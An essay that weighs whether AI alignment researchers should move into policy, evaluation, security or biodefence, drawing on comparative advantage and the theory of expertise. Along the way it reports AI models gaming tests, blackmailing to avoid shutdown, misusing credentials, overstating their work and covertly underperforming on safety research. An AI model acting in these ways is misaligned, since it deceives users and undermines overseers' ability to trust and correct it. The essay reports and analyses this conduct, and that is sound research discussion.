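# Are AI alignment researchers more useful than generalists in policy, evaluation, security and biodefence?

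## What alignment researchers do, and the moves in question

AI alignment is the effort to get an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend. These systems are mostly large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and Claude. They learn from large amounts of text and now often work as agents, running code, browsing the web and sending messages on someone's behalf. An alignment researcher is someone trained in machine learning (ML), the branch of computing in which programs learn from data, who tries to make such systems aligned or to detect when they are not.

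Only some hundreds of people do this work. Some in the field now expect that the methods developers already use to shape a model's behaviour (default training) will produce aligned systems without a further breakthrough. If they are right, many alignment researchers could do more good elsewhere, most obviously in AI governance, model evaluation, computer security or biodefence. But they might not be good at the new jobs, or better than the people who would otherwise take them.

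### The daily work

Some alignment researchers work on training. A developer first trains a model to predict human text, then applies reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more common. A model can sometimes score well without doing what the developer intended. If the grader runs a set of software tests, for example, the model can tamper with the tests. Jan Leike, who leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, recalls in *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026) that Claude Sonnet 3.7 tended to do this.

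Much of the job is finding out what in training caused a bad behaviour and writing better training material. Leike's main example is agentic misalignment, in which a model working as an agent acts against the people it serves, say by blackmailing someone to prevent its own shutdown. His colleagues wrote example answers for the model to imitate, new RL tasks, and synthetic data to train the grader. He reports that the behaviour fell to essentially zero from Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) onwards. People who do this work for a few years can build datasets and run and debug large training jobs. They also get a sense of how the problems a grader misses later affect the model's behaviour, which is harder to learn from reading.

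Others study a model's internals. A trained model is a very long list of numbers, its weights, and as it processes a sentence it produces further numbers, its activations. One of the simplest tools for reading activations is the linear probe. The researcher collects activations from cases where the model told the truth and cases where it lied, then looks for a weighted sum of the activations that separates the two groups. A high sum for a new answer flags a probable lie.

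In *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, Adrià Garriga-Alonso (writing as agarriga), formerly of the research groups FAR.AI and Redwood Research, singles out a 2025 experiment by Cundy and Gleave. They trained probes to detect lies, then used RL to train a model with a reward based on the probes' output. Lying fell from 25% to 5%. Because the probes stayed fixed throughout, the model might well have learned to fool them instead, and Garriga-Alonso says he is surprised that they held up. He adds that the model could reasonably have thought its user wanted the lie, so the result may not carry over to a model with aims of its own. This kind of work builds skill in linear algebra and statistics, and the habit of designing experiments that could fail.

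A third group writes tests for deception. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes three methods. Staff write fixed sets of tasks with pass criteria and run each new model through them. Some tasks check whether a model conceals an obstacle that kept it from finishing. Monitoring software flags suspicious behaviour during training and in the company's own use of its models. Auditor agents, which are AI systems with a large computing budget, repeatedly change a situation until the model under test misbehaves. They have caught models using other people's credentials and fabricating replacement records without telling the user.

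The persistent difficulty is that a model may recognise that it is being tested. OpenAI found that models that reason a great deal about a test's purpose respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases, the opposite of what one would expect if models behaved better when they recognised a test. Models that did better on the test still tended to do better in real use, so the test remained somewhat useful for comparing models. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* explains that some researchers deliberately build small misaligned models, called model organisms after the fruit flies and other species biologists study, so that they can try out remedies and measure whether they work. This work requires skill in writing scenarios, patience with long transcripts, and suspicion of one's own measurements.

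AI tools are changing all three jobs. According to Leike, Claude went from writing a minority of the Anthropic alignment team's research code to writing almost all of it during 2025, and it now also does most of the transcript reading. In an informal poll around November 2025, managers of alignment teams said they would give up 10–25% of their staff to keep their AI assistants. An employer in another field who hires an alignment researcher in 2026 is therefore hiring less for coding skill than it would have two years earlier, and more for judgement about how models behave and how tests mislead.

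### The four destinations

AI governance is how governments, companies and international bodies make and apply rules for AI. In a typical job, a policy adviser drafts a rule requiring developers to report dangerous test results, then has to persuade lawyers, ministers and the developers to accept it. One part of the field, technical AI governance, is technical work that helps design, check or enforce such rules, such as audits or ways of measuring how much computing power a developer has used.

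Model evaluation means structured tests of what an AI system can do or tends to do. A typical evaluator works at a government AI institute, which tests advanced models and advises ministers. In the weeks before a model's release, the evaluator tests whether the model can carry out a cyberattack. In computer security, a typical engineer protects a developer's model weights from theft or builds the sealed environments in which AI agents run. Biodefence is work to prevent, detect or withstand natural or deliberate epidemics. A biodefence scientist might sequence the genetic material in city wastewater to detect a new pathogen before hospitals notice it.

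Some of these jobs are much closer to alignment research than others. An alignment researcher who writes deception tests could start as an evaluator next month. The wastewater job requires training in biology, which almost no alignment researchers have, but biodefence also includes testing whether a language model would help someone make a pathogen, which is closer to their existing work.

Alignment researchers compete for these posts with generalists, whose main skills are in policy, law, management, advocacy or administration, and with specialists in other fields, such as security engineers, hardware engineers and virologists. Employers draw a similar line between technical and other staff. For technical roles, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses coding tests or technical interviews and can hire people of almost any nationality. Applicants for its other roles have interviews and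 sometimes give a presentation, and they must meet the civil service's nationality rules. But employers' "technical" category covers security engineers as well as alignment researchers, and treating the two as one causes a good deal of confusion in debates about these moves.

### Why anyone asks

Garriga-Alonso quit his AI safety job in December 2025 because, he told Transformer, there was "no point" in doing more speculative alignment work. He thinks the teams inside the developers should carry on and most of the others should find something else to do. Writing as agarriga, he lists problems to work on instead, including animal suffering, the welfare of digital minds, extreme concentration of power and bioterrorism, and he wants investment in faster biodefence technology. He leaves out computer security because he doubts that the security of data centres is a real problem. That doubt was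 easier to defend before the summer of 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI's own agents, set to complete a cybersecurity test, broke into the AI company Hugging Face. He also lists problems rather than jobs, and does not argue that someone who trains probes would be good at working on any of them.

The proposal rests on an expected-value calculation. Suppose a researcher used to think that the world would almost certainly fail at alignment without more research, and now thinks there is a 99% chance that default training suffices. The research then matters only in the remaining 1% of cases, so its expected value has fallen about a hundredfold. *You're allowed to care about things besides AI safety* recounts a conversation with a safety researcher in roughly this position, whose colleagues kept telling him to work for the sake of the 1%. They have a point, because 1% of an enormous stake is still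 enormous, but they leave out the opportunity cost, which is the value of the best other work he could do.

Researchers dispute the premise. Leike wrote in January 2026 that "This is the most optimistic I've been about alignment". He cited automated audits in which Anthropic's models of late 2025 misbehaved much less than those of that spring, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did about as well as the best Anthropic models. The same month David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress in alignment, Transformer reported. Leike's optimism supports redeployment less than it appears to, though, because it assumes that alignment work continues. He calls the audits very imperfect, and says that present methods rely on people being able to read and understand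 what a model does and that overseeing models beyond that point remains an unsolved problem.

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, takes the opposite view of the models themselves. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), he describes Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 overselling their work, stopping early while claiming to have finished, and cheating on very hard tasks without making this clear. He grants that he uses them on harder and less checkable tasks than most people do, and he gives about a 70% chance that this exact behaviour will be greatly reduced within a year. He expects it to last longest where experts disagree about what good work is. In September 2026, OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and had not done,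 and that it pushed ahead without asking for permission, according to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*. OpenAI had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, by November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195*. One can read the episode either way, since ordinary training produced a less honest model but ordinary testing caught the problem before release.

Even full agreement about today's models would not settle what alignment research is worth, because someone can believe that default training mostly works and still have good reason to stay in the field. In *Does most AI x-risk come from mostly-aligned models?*, Rohan Subramani (2026) gives a probability of about 90% that current systems already strike a reasonable balance of what developers and users intend on the vast majority of inputs and, if so, about 80% that this will last until early superintelligence.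 He still thinks the chance of an existential catastrophe from misalignment would exceed 10% in such a world, because of what happens on the rare remaining inputs. Owen Cotton-Barratt, in the same exchange, did not go that far.

If alignment researchers move, someone else would also have to do the remaining research. Leike plans to build a model that does alignment research as well as people do and that they can trust with it. In November 2026 Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, relayed a finding from OpenAI's alignment blog. On otherwise matched coding tasks, the model met about 10% of hidden marking criteria when the task was framed as safety research and about 16% when it was framed as capabilities work. Marcus Williams, commenting on the result, said there was no evidence that the underperformance was strategic; the model may be treating such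 tasks as dubious while avoiding an open refusal. Whatever the cause, a developer cannot yet rely on such a model to do safety research in place of people.

### How many people

The best recent estimate, from September 2025, is about 600 full-time equivalents in technical AI safety and about 500 in non-technical work, which covers governance, policy and advocacy. Three years earlier, the same analyst's figures were about 300 and 100. The method is rough. The analyst used web searches and an AI research tool to find AI safety organisations, looked at their websites, and estimated how many people at each one do relevant work. The analyst found 70 technical organisations, a few of which have since closed, and 45 non-technical ones.

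The technical total is probably too low. It leaves out academics who do safety research without using the label, as well as many Chinese groups. It also counts 10 technical staff at one Berkeley research centre, though a member of the centre put the number at 18. In the other direction, the table counts Apart Research twice. The governance total includes all the staff of some broad institutes, including a Cambridge centre where one staff member guessed that perhaps a quarter of the work concerns the risks of very advanced AI. But it leaves out Anthropic's policy staff.

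"Technical AI safety" is also wider than alignment research. The three organisations that the table classes under evaluations account for 100 of the full-time equivalents, and five small AI security groups account for another 21. So around a fifth of the supposed pool of movers already works in or next to evaluation or security, two of the four destinations. Both fields are also small enough for modest moves to matter. If sixty people left technical safety for governance, technical safety would shrink by a tenth and governance would grow by about an eighth.

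### Does the field need technical people, and does it need these?

AISI says it was founded because responsible action on AI requires technical expertise "in the heart of government". That need does not by itself justify moving alignment researchers into government, because a ministry could also meet it with an ML engineer who has never worked on alignment, a security specialist, or, in some posts, a generalist who has learned enough to follow the experts.

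Any proposed move therefore raises the questions of whether the field needs technical people and whether it needs alignment researchers in particular. A rule on AI chip exports may depend on someone who knows how chips work, which is a strong reason to hire a hardware engineer. A rule that requires developers to test for deception needs someone who knows how such tests fail, and the people who know that best are mostly the ones who write them. Even if the answer to both questions is yes, the move is justified only if it also fits comparative advantage, roughly who gives up least by taking the job. The best evaluator of deception tests may also be the person whose departure would most harm alignment research.

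## Comparative advantage, absolute advantage and the value of a move

The idea of comparative advantage comes from the economics of trade. In *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, David Ricardo (1817) imagined England and Portugal each making cloth and wine. A given quantity of cloth takes 100 men a year to make in England and 90 in Portugal, and a given quantity of wine takes 120 men a year in England and 80 in Portugal. Portugal has an absolute advantage in both goods because it needs less labour to make either. Ricardo argued that Portugal should still buy its cloth from England.

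The reason is opportunity cost. When Portugal makes a unit of cloth, it uses labour that could have made 1.125 units of wine (90 ÷ 80). England gives up only about 0.83 units (100 ÷ 120), so it has the comparative advantage in cloth. If each country makes one unit of each good, England needs 220 men and Portugal 170. If England instead makes two units of cloth and Portugal two units of wine, they produce the same total, but England needs only 200 men and Portugal 160.

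In a footnote, Ricardo applied the same reasoning to two men who both make shoes and hats. One is a fifth better at making hats and a third better at making shoes, and both men gain if he makes only shoes and leaves the hats to the other. The best candidate for a job can therefore do more good by leaving it to someone else.

Ricardo assumed that capital and labour do not move freely between countries. If they did, he wrote, it would be better to make both wine and cloth in Portugal. The assumption partly holds for people, because nobody can transfer a generalist's working hours to a researcher. But a funder can stop paying the generalist and hire a second researcher, if one is available, and then absolute advantage matters again.

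### An invented example

In an invented example, an alignment researcher can produce 10 units of alignment work or 6 units of policy work in a year, while a generalist can produce 1 unit of alignment work or 5 of policy work. The researcher is better at both. But the researcher gives up about 1.67 units of alignment work (10 ÷ 6) for each unit of policy work, and the generalist gives up only 0.2, so the generalist has the comparative advantage in policy.

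Whether the researcher should move also depends on the relative value of the two kinds of work. Let a unit of policy work be worth 1 and a unit of alignment work be worth *w*. If there are unlimited policy posts, the researcher contributes 10*w* by staying and 6 by moving, and should move when *w* is below 0.6. The generalist should work in policy when *w* is below 5.

Now suppose there is only one policy post. If the researcher takes it, the generalist has to do alignment work instead, and together they produce 6 + *w*. If the researcher stays in alignment, the two produce 5 + 10*w*. The researcher should take the post only if the first total is larger, which requires *w* to be below about 0.11.

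| Value of *w* | Researcher in alignment, generalist in policy | Both in policy (needs two posts) | Researcher in policy, generalist in alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 11 | 7 |
| 0.3 | 8 | 11 | 6.3 |
| 0.05 | 5.5 | 11 | 6.05 |

When *w* is 0.3, the researcher should move if there are two posts but not if there is only one. In the second case, the researcher would give up 10 units of alignment work to displace someone who does the policy job nearly as well.

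Comparative advantage gives the order in which people should move. As *w* falls from a high level, the generalist should leave alignment for policy when it reaches 5, and the researcher only when it reaches 0.6. Whether anyone should move depends on *w*, which falls if alignment proves easy, and on how many posts there are. If the researcher's new confidence in default training cuts his estimate of *w* a hundredfold, from 5 to 0.05, he should take a policy post even if it is the only one. If the cut is from 100 to 1, he should stay in alignment. Two people can therefore agree about how hard alignment is and still disagree about moving, because they started with different views of how much policy work matters. Since *w* is a ratio, it also falls when policy work becomes more valuable, even if alignment gets no easier.

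### Fit, replaceability and marginal value

Career advisers use several other terms that people confuse with comparative advantage. 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice to people who want to do good, set out the main ones in 2018 in *Should you play to your comparative advantage when choosing your career?* It defines personal fit as someone's long-term productivity in a job relative to the average for others likely to take it. If the generalist is the typical applicant for the policy post, the researcher's fit for it is 6 ÷ 5, or 1.2. Compared with other alignment researchers, the same person's fit for alignment work might be only 1. A researcher who considered only fit would move at any value of *w*, which is wrong.

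Replaceability concerns what happens to a job if a particular person turns it down. If there is only one policy post, the researcher would produce 6 units in it, but the generalist would have produced 5, so the researcher adds only 1. Replaceability matters just as much in the job the researcher leaves. Suppose the old employer could hire someone who produces 8 units of alignment work and would otherwise have done nothing useful. The researcher's departure then reduces the value of alignment work by 2*w* instead of 10*w*, and with unlimited policy posts the threshold rises from 0.6 to 3. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) states that Anthropic has "far more exciting research directions than researchers", which suggests that departing staff are hard to replace. But a lab can have unexplored research directions without having funded vacancies that nobody can fill.

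The variable *w* is a marginal value, meaning the value of the next unit of work given what other people are already doing. Someone can think that alignment matters more than anything else and still put *w* close to zero if they expect others to do the next piece of work anyway.

In an example from 80,000 Hours, Carlie would have 2 units of impact in research or 7 in outreach, and Dave would have 1 or 4. With one post of each kind, Carlie should do outreach and Dave research, for a total of 8 instead of 6. 80,000 Hours concludes that Dave has the comparative advantage in research. By Ricardo's test, Carlie has it, because she gives up 3.5 units of outreach for each unit of research and Dave gives up 4. The recommended allocation is still right, because Carlie would lose 5 units of impact by doing research and Dave loses only 3. In the article's appendix, Dave's outreach figure is 3, and the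 two tests agree. 80,000 Hours says in the article that it is unsure how best to define the terms.

When *w* is below 0.11, the generalist in the invented example still has the comparative advantage in policy by Ricardo's test, but the researcher should take the single post. In Ricardo's example, labour can be divided between cloth and wine in any proportion, whereas a ministry with one vacancy has to choose one person. For that kind of decision, comparing the totals directly is safer than asking who has the comparative advantage.

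Choosing work by comparative advantage also requires other people to adjust to one's choice. If Dave will do outreach whatever happens, Carlie should do research, where she has 2 units of impact, because a second person in outreach adds nothing. In trade, prices cause this adjustment, but alignment researchers have no price that shows what a year of policy work is worth. 80,000 Hours therefore suggests asking hiring managers how good the other candidates are and what they would do if turned down. The answer can change the decision. If the displaced generalist in the invented example could find other work worth 4 units, the researcher should take the single post whenever *w* is below 0.5.

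One reply, *Comparative advantage does not mean doing the thing you're best at*, comes from someone who hires for the Centre for Effective Altruism, an organisation that supports people trying to do as much good as they can. Some candidates had told the writer that they should stay in their current job because they were the best in the world at running their company's obscure database. They were considering the supply of labour but not the demand, since hardly anyone needs that database. The writer adds that candidates rarely know who else is applying, so they should apply and let the hiring manager compare them. This advice is good but limited, because the hiring manager for a policy post can see that the researcher would produce 6 units and the generalist 5, but knows much less about the 10 units of alignment work that the researcher would give up.

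### What the example leaves out

The second person in a field usually adds less than the first, because the first has taken the most useful work. If the researcher joins the generalist in policy and adds 3 units instead of 6, the threshold falls from 0.6 to 0.3. Returns diminish in alignment too, so *w* rises as people leave, and people should stop leaving well before the field is empty.

The two kinds of work can also depend on each other. For example, a good test for deception and a rule requiring developers to use it each achieve little without the other. 80,000 Hours works through the extreme case, in which total value is the product of the two kinds of work. In the invented example, that product is 10 × 5 = 50 if both people stay in the work they are good at, 6 if they swap, and 0 if both go into policy. The dependence is weaker in real cases, but anyone planning to send most alignment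 researchers into governance would have to explain who will design the tests that the new rules require.

Time spent retraining reduces the value of a move. If the researcher needs a year to learn the policy job and then stays for four, average output over the five years is 4.8 units a year. That lowers the threshold with unlimited posts to 0.48. With a single post, there is no longer a case for moving, because an experienced generalist produces 5 units a year. Retraining time matters more the faster AI develops, because fewer useful years remain afterwards.

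The comparison also depends on pay. If a researcher costs an employer twice as much as a generalist, the same budget buys 6 units of policy work from one researcher or 10 from two generalists. A researcher who takes a pay cut to move may donate less to charity, and the lost donations are part of the opportunity cost.

The figures of 10 and 6 are averages, and people within each group differ a great deal. A researcher who would produce 4 units of alignment work or 6 of policy work should move if *w* is below 1.5, while one who would produce 12 or 2 should move only if *w* is below about 0.17. 80,000 Hours' *Personal fit* points out that if the top 30% in a field produce twice the average, someone who expects to be in that group may do better there than in a field twice as important where they expect to be average. The first researchers to consider are therefore those who are middling at research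 and unusually good at explaining it to officials, though they may not be the ones who volunteer.

Moving from research to policy is probably easier than moving back. A computer science degree can help in a policy application, while policy experience does little for an application to a research team, and research skills become outdated quickly in a field whose methods change every year. This is a reason for someone undecided to start in research and for someone already there to be slow to leave. Suppose *w* is 0.5 this year and is equally likely to be 0 or 1 next year. A researcher who moves now and cannot return contributes 6 in each year, or 12 in total. One who waits and then chooses contributes 5 this year and an average of 8 next year, or 13 in total. Moving now is best, with a total of 14, only if the researcher can return freely. So even when *w* is below the threshold, waiting can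 be right if *w* is uncertain and returning is hard.

80,000 Hours expects a community to become more like the general population as it grows, which makes rare skills more valuable. As AI governance grows, it should attract more experienced policy staff, because they are much more common than ML researchers. If the generalist's 5 becomes a 7, the researcher loses even the absolute advantage in an ordinary policy post.

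### Automated alignment research

A researcher's next unit of work also loses value if a machine would do it anyway. Similarly, Ricardo wrote that if England discovered a much better way of making wine, it might swap industries with Portugal, with England making all the wine and Portugal all the cloth.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports a test of how well AI agents do alignment research. The work came out of Anthropic and its fellowship programme. The test covered ten alignment failures that public benchmarks already measure, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards). For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the existing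 research, proposed a training method, trained a small open model for about 30 minutes, received a score and tried again.

The score measured how much of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect one was closed by training. Chen and colleagues averaged it across three to five benchmarks in a way that gave a method zero if even one benchmark failed to improve. They also rejected methods that damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions. The agents made progress on all ten failures and, according to Anthropic, closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. The gains carried over to a benchmark the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times as large.

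For comparison, 28 researchers each spent up to eight hours devising methods for the same benchmarks. They had worked in technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so.

The comparison favours the agents. The researchers could not see a score and improve their ideas, while the agents tried about 150 methods per failure, and the highest of 150 noisy scores is bound to be partly luck. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the checks on general ability and scored above zero, but a second attempt might have fixed this. Anthropic's figures for deception are 85% for the agents and 20% for the researchers, but the 20% is an average over six researchers' proposals,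 and the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human one. Chen and colleagues see the results as evidence for a division of labour in which people choose the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find. They say they do not treat the results as a direct comparison.

Another part of the study is more informative about *w*. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others, and the two sets did about equally well. An agent costs about $4 an hour in model fees, while the researchers received $150 an hour. Five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost about $960, before the cost of training the models, while eight hours of one researcher's time costs $1,200. For this kind of work, which is mostly choosing among known training methods and tuning them against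 a fixed test, the value of a human researcher's next unit has probably fallen a long way. Two other results support this. In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) built an agent that reduced sycophancy and political bias with little human help, and Wen and colleagues found that agents outperformed people at training a strong model under a weaker model's supervision. But all three studies come from Anthropic's staff and fellows and gave the agents well-defined tasks.

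The agents also depended on earlier human research. On sycophancy, 98% of their proposals used one published technique. When Chen and colleagues removed the initial literature review, the share of the gap closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7%, though they ran each version only once. A failure that nobody has noticed yet has no literature or benchmark for agents to use. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements survive heavy reinforcement learning on other tasks, and the strongest researchers at the leading developers might have done better than the 28. The paper was first published as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title drops "Reliably" and adds "Well-characterized", which describes the result more accurately. Nobody tested agents on policy work. If they are just as good at drafting rules and briefing ministers, the value of a human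 unit falls in both fields and *w* may hardly change.

Much of alignment research has no score to improve. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, an AISI paper, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) focus on tasks that lack clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One is deciding what a good result on an honesty test implies about a model that nobody can safely try out in a dangerous situation. Another is combining many pieces of evidence that share hidden assumptions. They expect agents' mistakes on such tasks to be harder to catch than people's, partly because developers train agents to produce work that human reviewers approve of. An agent might also make mistakes that no person would, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. Their case rests on argument rather than experiment, but nothing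 in the August study contradicts it.

If they are right, *w* is falling for some alignment researchers and steady or even rising for others. Researchers who spend their days tuning training methods against benchmarks have good reason to consider other work. But the ability to judge whether evidence about a model supports the conclusions drawn from it becomes more useful as agents produce more of that evidence. Government AI institutes need that judgement too, so the researchers whom automation frees first may not be the ones they most want to hire.

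## Kinds of technical expertise: doing research, understanding it, and being believed

A ministry that says it needs technical people may want someone who can run experiments on a model, or only someone who can follow the argument when experimenters disagree. *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (Collins and Evans, 2002) calls the first ability contributory expertise, which is enough to contribute to the science of a field. It calls the second interactional expertise, which is enough to hold an interesting conversation with the scientists and analyse what they do.

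Collins and Evans (2015) later made the second definition more demanding. In *Expertise Revisited I*, an interactional expert is someone fluent in the spoken language of a specialism, who can make technical judgements as good as a practitioner's without being able to do the practitioner's work. People acquire this fluency through long immersion in conversation with specialists, because specialists say a good deal that they never write down.

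The way specialists themselves work makes the idea sound less strange. Collins (2016) points out in *Studies of Expertise and Experience* that a physicist on a large project learns one or two narrow jobs and understands the others by talking to colleagues. Peer reviewers have seldom done the experiments they judge. When Collins sat in on committees making technical decisions, including some at the US National Science Foundation, the members talked and did no calculations.

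The 2002 paper also describes referred expertise, which managers of large scientific projects often have. They may never have done the science they manage, but they have done original work in a related field and know what such work involves. An alignment researcher running a biodefence programme would have this kind of expertise, and so would a physicist.

### Can an outsider pass as an expert?

Collins spent about ten years from the mid-1990s among the physicists trying to detect gravitational waves, tiny ripples in space-time. He could not do their calculations or help build their instruments, but he thought he could understand the field well enough to make reasonable technical judgements. *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2016) describes how he tested this. A physicist sent seven technical questions to Collins and to another gravitational-wave physicist.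 Nine more physicists then read both sets of answers, knowing that one set came from Collins. Seven could not tell which it was, and two took Collins for the real physicist.

The rules helped him. The organisers banned mathematical questions, nobody asked about his career, and someone edited the answers to remove obvious stylistic clues. Collins and Evans do not require every interactional expert to pass such a test, since few people could match his years of immersion. In another version of the game, blind people pretended to be sighted and sighted people pretended to be blind. The blind succeeded far more often, by 86% to 13%, presumably because they spend their lives talking to sighted people, while most sighted people rarely talk to the blind.

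By 2015 Collins had been attending only about one physics meeting a year, and he arranged a second test to see how much expertise he had lost. Nine people answered eight new questions. Markers gave each answer one to four points, for a maximum of 32.

| Who answered | Average marks from four gravitational-wave physicists | Average marks from two social scientists new to the subject |
|---|---|---|
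| Three gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 19 |
| Collins | 25 | 20 |
| Three astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department | 19 | 17 |
| Two social scientists who knew Collins's work | 17 | 19 |

Although the astronomers worked in the same department as gravitational-wave physicists, they did only slightly better than the social scientists. The groups were tiny, and Collins organised the test himself. But if AI is similar, a scientific background alone gives an alignment researcher little to offer on virology, and an official who has spent years talking to evaluators may understand evaluations better than an ML engineer who has not.

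### Objections

Rodrigo Ribeiro, who worked on some of the early experiments, and his co-author Lima later argued that deep understanding has to rest on practice. They also thought that the imitation game measures the judges' skill more than the pretenders' knowledge. Colour-blind judges, for example, know that other people wrongly imagine them reading traffic lights by position, so they can use a question about traffic lights to catch pretenders. In *A thousand words is worth a picture*, Collins and Evans (2016) accept that the judge matters, but reply that a colour-blind pretender must still give plausible answers about seeing colour, and can only have learned them from other people. This is a convincing defence of the concept, but it leaves open how long learning from talk takes. Collins and Evans expect people to learn faster if they also watch the work being done.

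Selinger and Mix, in *On interactional expertise*, object that the concept puts activists, journalists, sociologists and some science administrators on the same level. This matters for hiring because people who talk fluently about AI may come from any of these backgrounds and differ widely in how much they understand. *Developing a theoretical scaffolding for interactional competence* proposes a lower grade for outsiders who work alongside laboratory scientists and know enough to ask useful questions but are not experts. Much policy work probably needs no more than this.

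A reviewer in *American Scientist* (2008) complained that Collins and Evans's *Rethinking Expertise* (2007) does not tell an official which fields are relevant to a decision, which experts to trust or how much interactional expertise is enough. For governments, this is the most serious difficulty with their scheme, which works when one specialism is plainly the right one, but less well when several compete. Whether a developer can contain a dangerous model, for instance, is a question for both alignment researchers and security engineers, and an official fluent in one field will not know from that how much weight to give the other.

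### Credentials and inside knowledge

Credentials are the degrees, publications and job titles that make other people listen. People can have expertise without them. After the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, radioactive fallout contaminated the hills of Cumbria in north-west England. The local sheep farmers knew a great deal about their animals and how rainwater behaves on the hills, but government scientists were reluctant to take their advice. Collins and Evans credit the farmers with contributory expertise, and suggest they might have done better with a go-between, such as a Greenpeace scientist, who could put their case in terms the officials would accept. As an opposite example, Collins and Evans give Martin Fleischmann, the co-founder of cold fusion, who was highly qualified and went on believing in cold fusion after most scientists had given it up.

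Brian Wynne, who carried out the study of the farmers, says that Collins and Evans misread his work (Wynne 2008). He asks whether such disputes are about knowledge at all or about people's concerns. The same doubt applies to AI policy. A minister who rejects a rule because of its cost may already understand the technology well, and a better-qualified adviser will not help.

The right-hand column of the table shows why credentials still matter. The social scientists who were new to the subject gave everyone between 17 and 20 marks. A legislator's aide who cannot tell good technical answers from bad ones has to go by who is speaking, so an alignment researcher's doctorate and years at a well-known developer help in a meeting. But a generalist can bring a computer science professor, who has similar credentials.

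Inside knowledge means knowing how developers currently build and test their most capable models, much of which they do not publish. Many alignment researchers have never had it, because they work at universities or small non-profits. For those who do have it, the knowledge starts to go out of date when they leave the developer.

Collins's second test gives some idea of how this happens. He was sure that the physicists had wrongly explained why one might build a detector underground. His own answer was the gravitational pull of air masses moved by the wind, which had been a good answer ten years earlier, but physicists had since concluded that ripples in the ground were a more serious problem. Collins thinks a short conversation would have filled technical gaps like this one. He found it much harder to replace his knowledge of whom to believe. The emails he saved from the first two days after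 the first detection, in September 2015, had 45 authors, and he roughly knew 20 of them. He reckons he would have known about 40 a few years earlier.

AI changes faster than the design of gravitational-wave detectors. Someone who left Anthropic's alignment team at the beginning of 2025 missed the year in which Claude began writing most of the team's code. Former colleagues can explain some of what that person missed, if their employer lets them. Detailed knowledge of training methods probably stays useful for about a year, and knowledge of which people and results to trust for somewhat longer.

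### Three tasks

Some AI rules use a compute threshold, which means they apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computation. A legislator's aide who wants to understand such a rule will ask why computation is a sign of danger, how developers count it and how they might stay just below the threshold. The lower grade of expertise, interactional competence, is enough to answer, because researchers have published answers to all these questions and different aides will ask much the same ones. A capable generalist could probably acquire that competence in a few weeks, and might then explain the rule better than a researcher.

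Judging whether a developer's evaluation supports its safety claim is harder. A developer might report that a model failed a set of hacking tasks and conclude that the model is safe to release. Collins and Evans describe how Collins questioned a similar inference in 2000, in an argument with Barry Barish, the director of LIGO, the American project to build two large gravitational-wave detectors. Barish said that a 40-metre prototype had already reduced noise to the level the 4-kilometre detectors would need, so the extra length would provide the remaining sensitivity. Collins asked whether the prototype had used power recycling, which puts more light into the instrument and which the large detectors would depend on. It had not. Barish agreed that power recycling could add noise, though he thought hard work would deal with it.

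Someone reading the hacking evaluation should ask the same kind of question, such as whether the tested model had the tools and computing budget a real attacker would give it. Collins could press the point without being able to do the physics, but by then he had spent years among the physicists, and he had based his case on the arguments of Bob Spero, a disaffected LIGO scientist. His interactional expertise let him recognise and pursue a good objection, which is different from thinking of one.

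Most of this task therefore needs interactional expertise. A generalist who works beside evaluators every day might acquire enough in one to three years, much less than Collins's decade, because they do not have to pass for an evaluator. But someone may need contributory expertise to rerun the tests with better prompts and tools and see whether the model can do more than the developer found. Someone may also have to find out whether the developer's training could have taught the model to recognise the tests, which takes current inside knowledge or a developer willing to tell them.

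Designing a new test for deception takes contributory expertise from the start. The designer has to invent a situation in which lying would help the model, keep the model from detecting the test, and rule out that the model misunderstood its instructions. A reasonable guess is that someone who already knows ML would need two or three years to learn to do this, since the researchers whom Chen and colleagues compared with AI agents had about that much experience on average. A generalist who cannot program might need four or five years to become a researcher who can do it.

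### Can an AI assistant fill the gap?

In 2016 Collins called fluent speech by computers "a distant dream". Language models now talk fluently about most technical subjects. If people can learn to understand a specialist field from language alone, it is harder to deny that a program trained on language could learn much of it too. Collins denied this, arguing that a computer cannot become a member of a social group.

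One of Collins's stories shows what an assistant might miss. In 1996 the physicist Joe Weber published a paper claiming a correlation between bursts of gamma rays and the gravitational waves he believed he had detected years before. Collins asked around and found that nobody else had read it, because physicists no longer took Weber seriously. The paper looks respectable, and in 2015 it still passed the software that a preprint server uses to screen submissions. A present-day model would probably judge the paper better, because people have written about Weber's reputation. But alignment researchers may have voiced their doubts about a benchmark released last month only in conversation, which an assistant does not hear.

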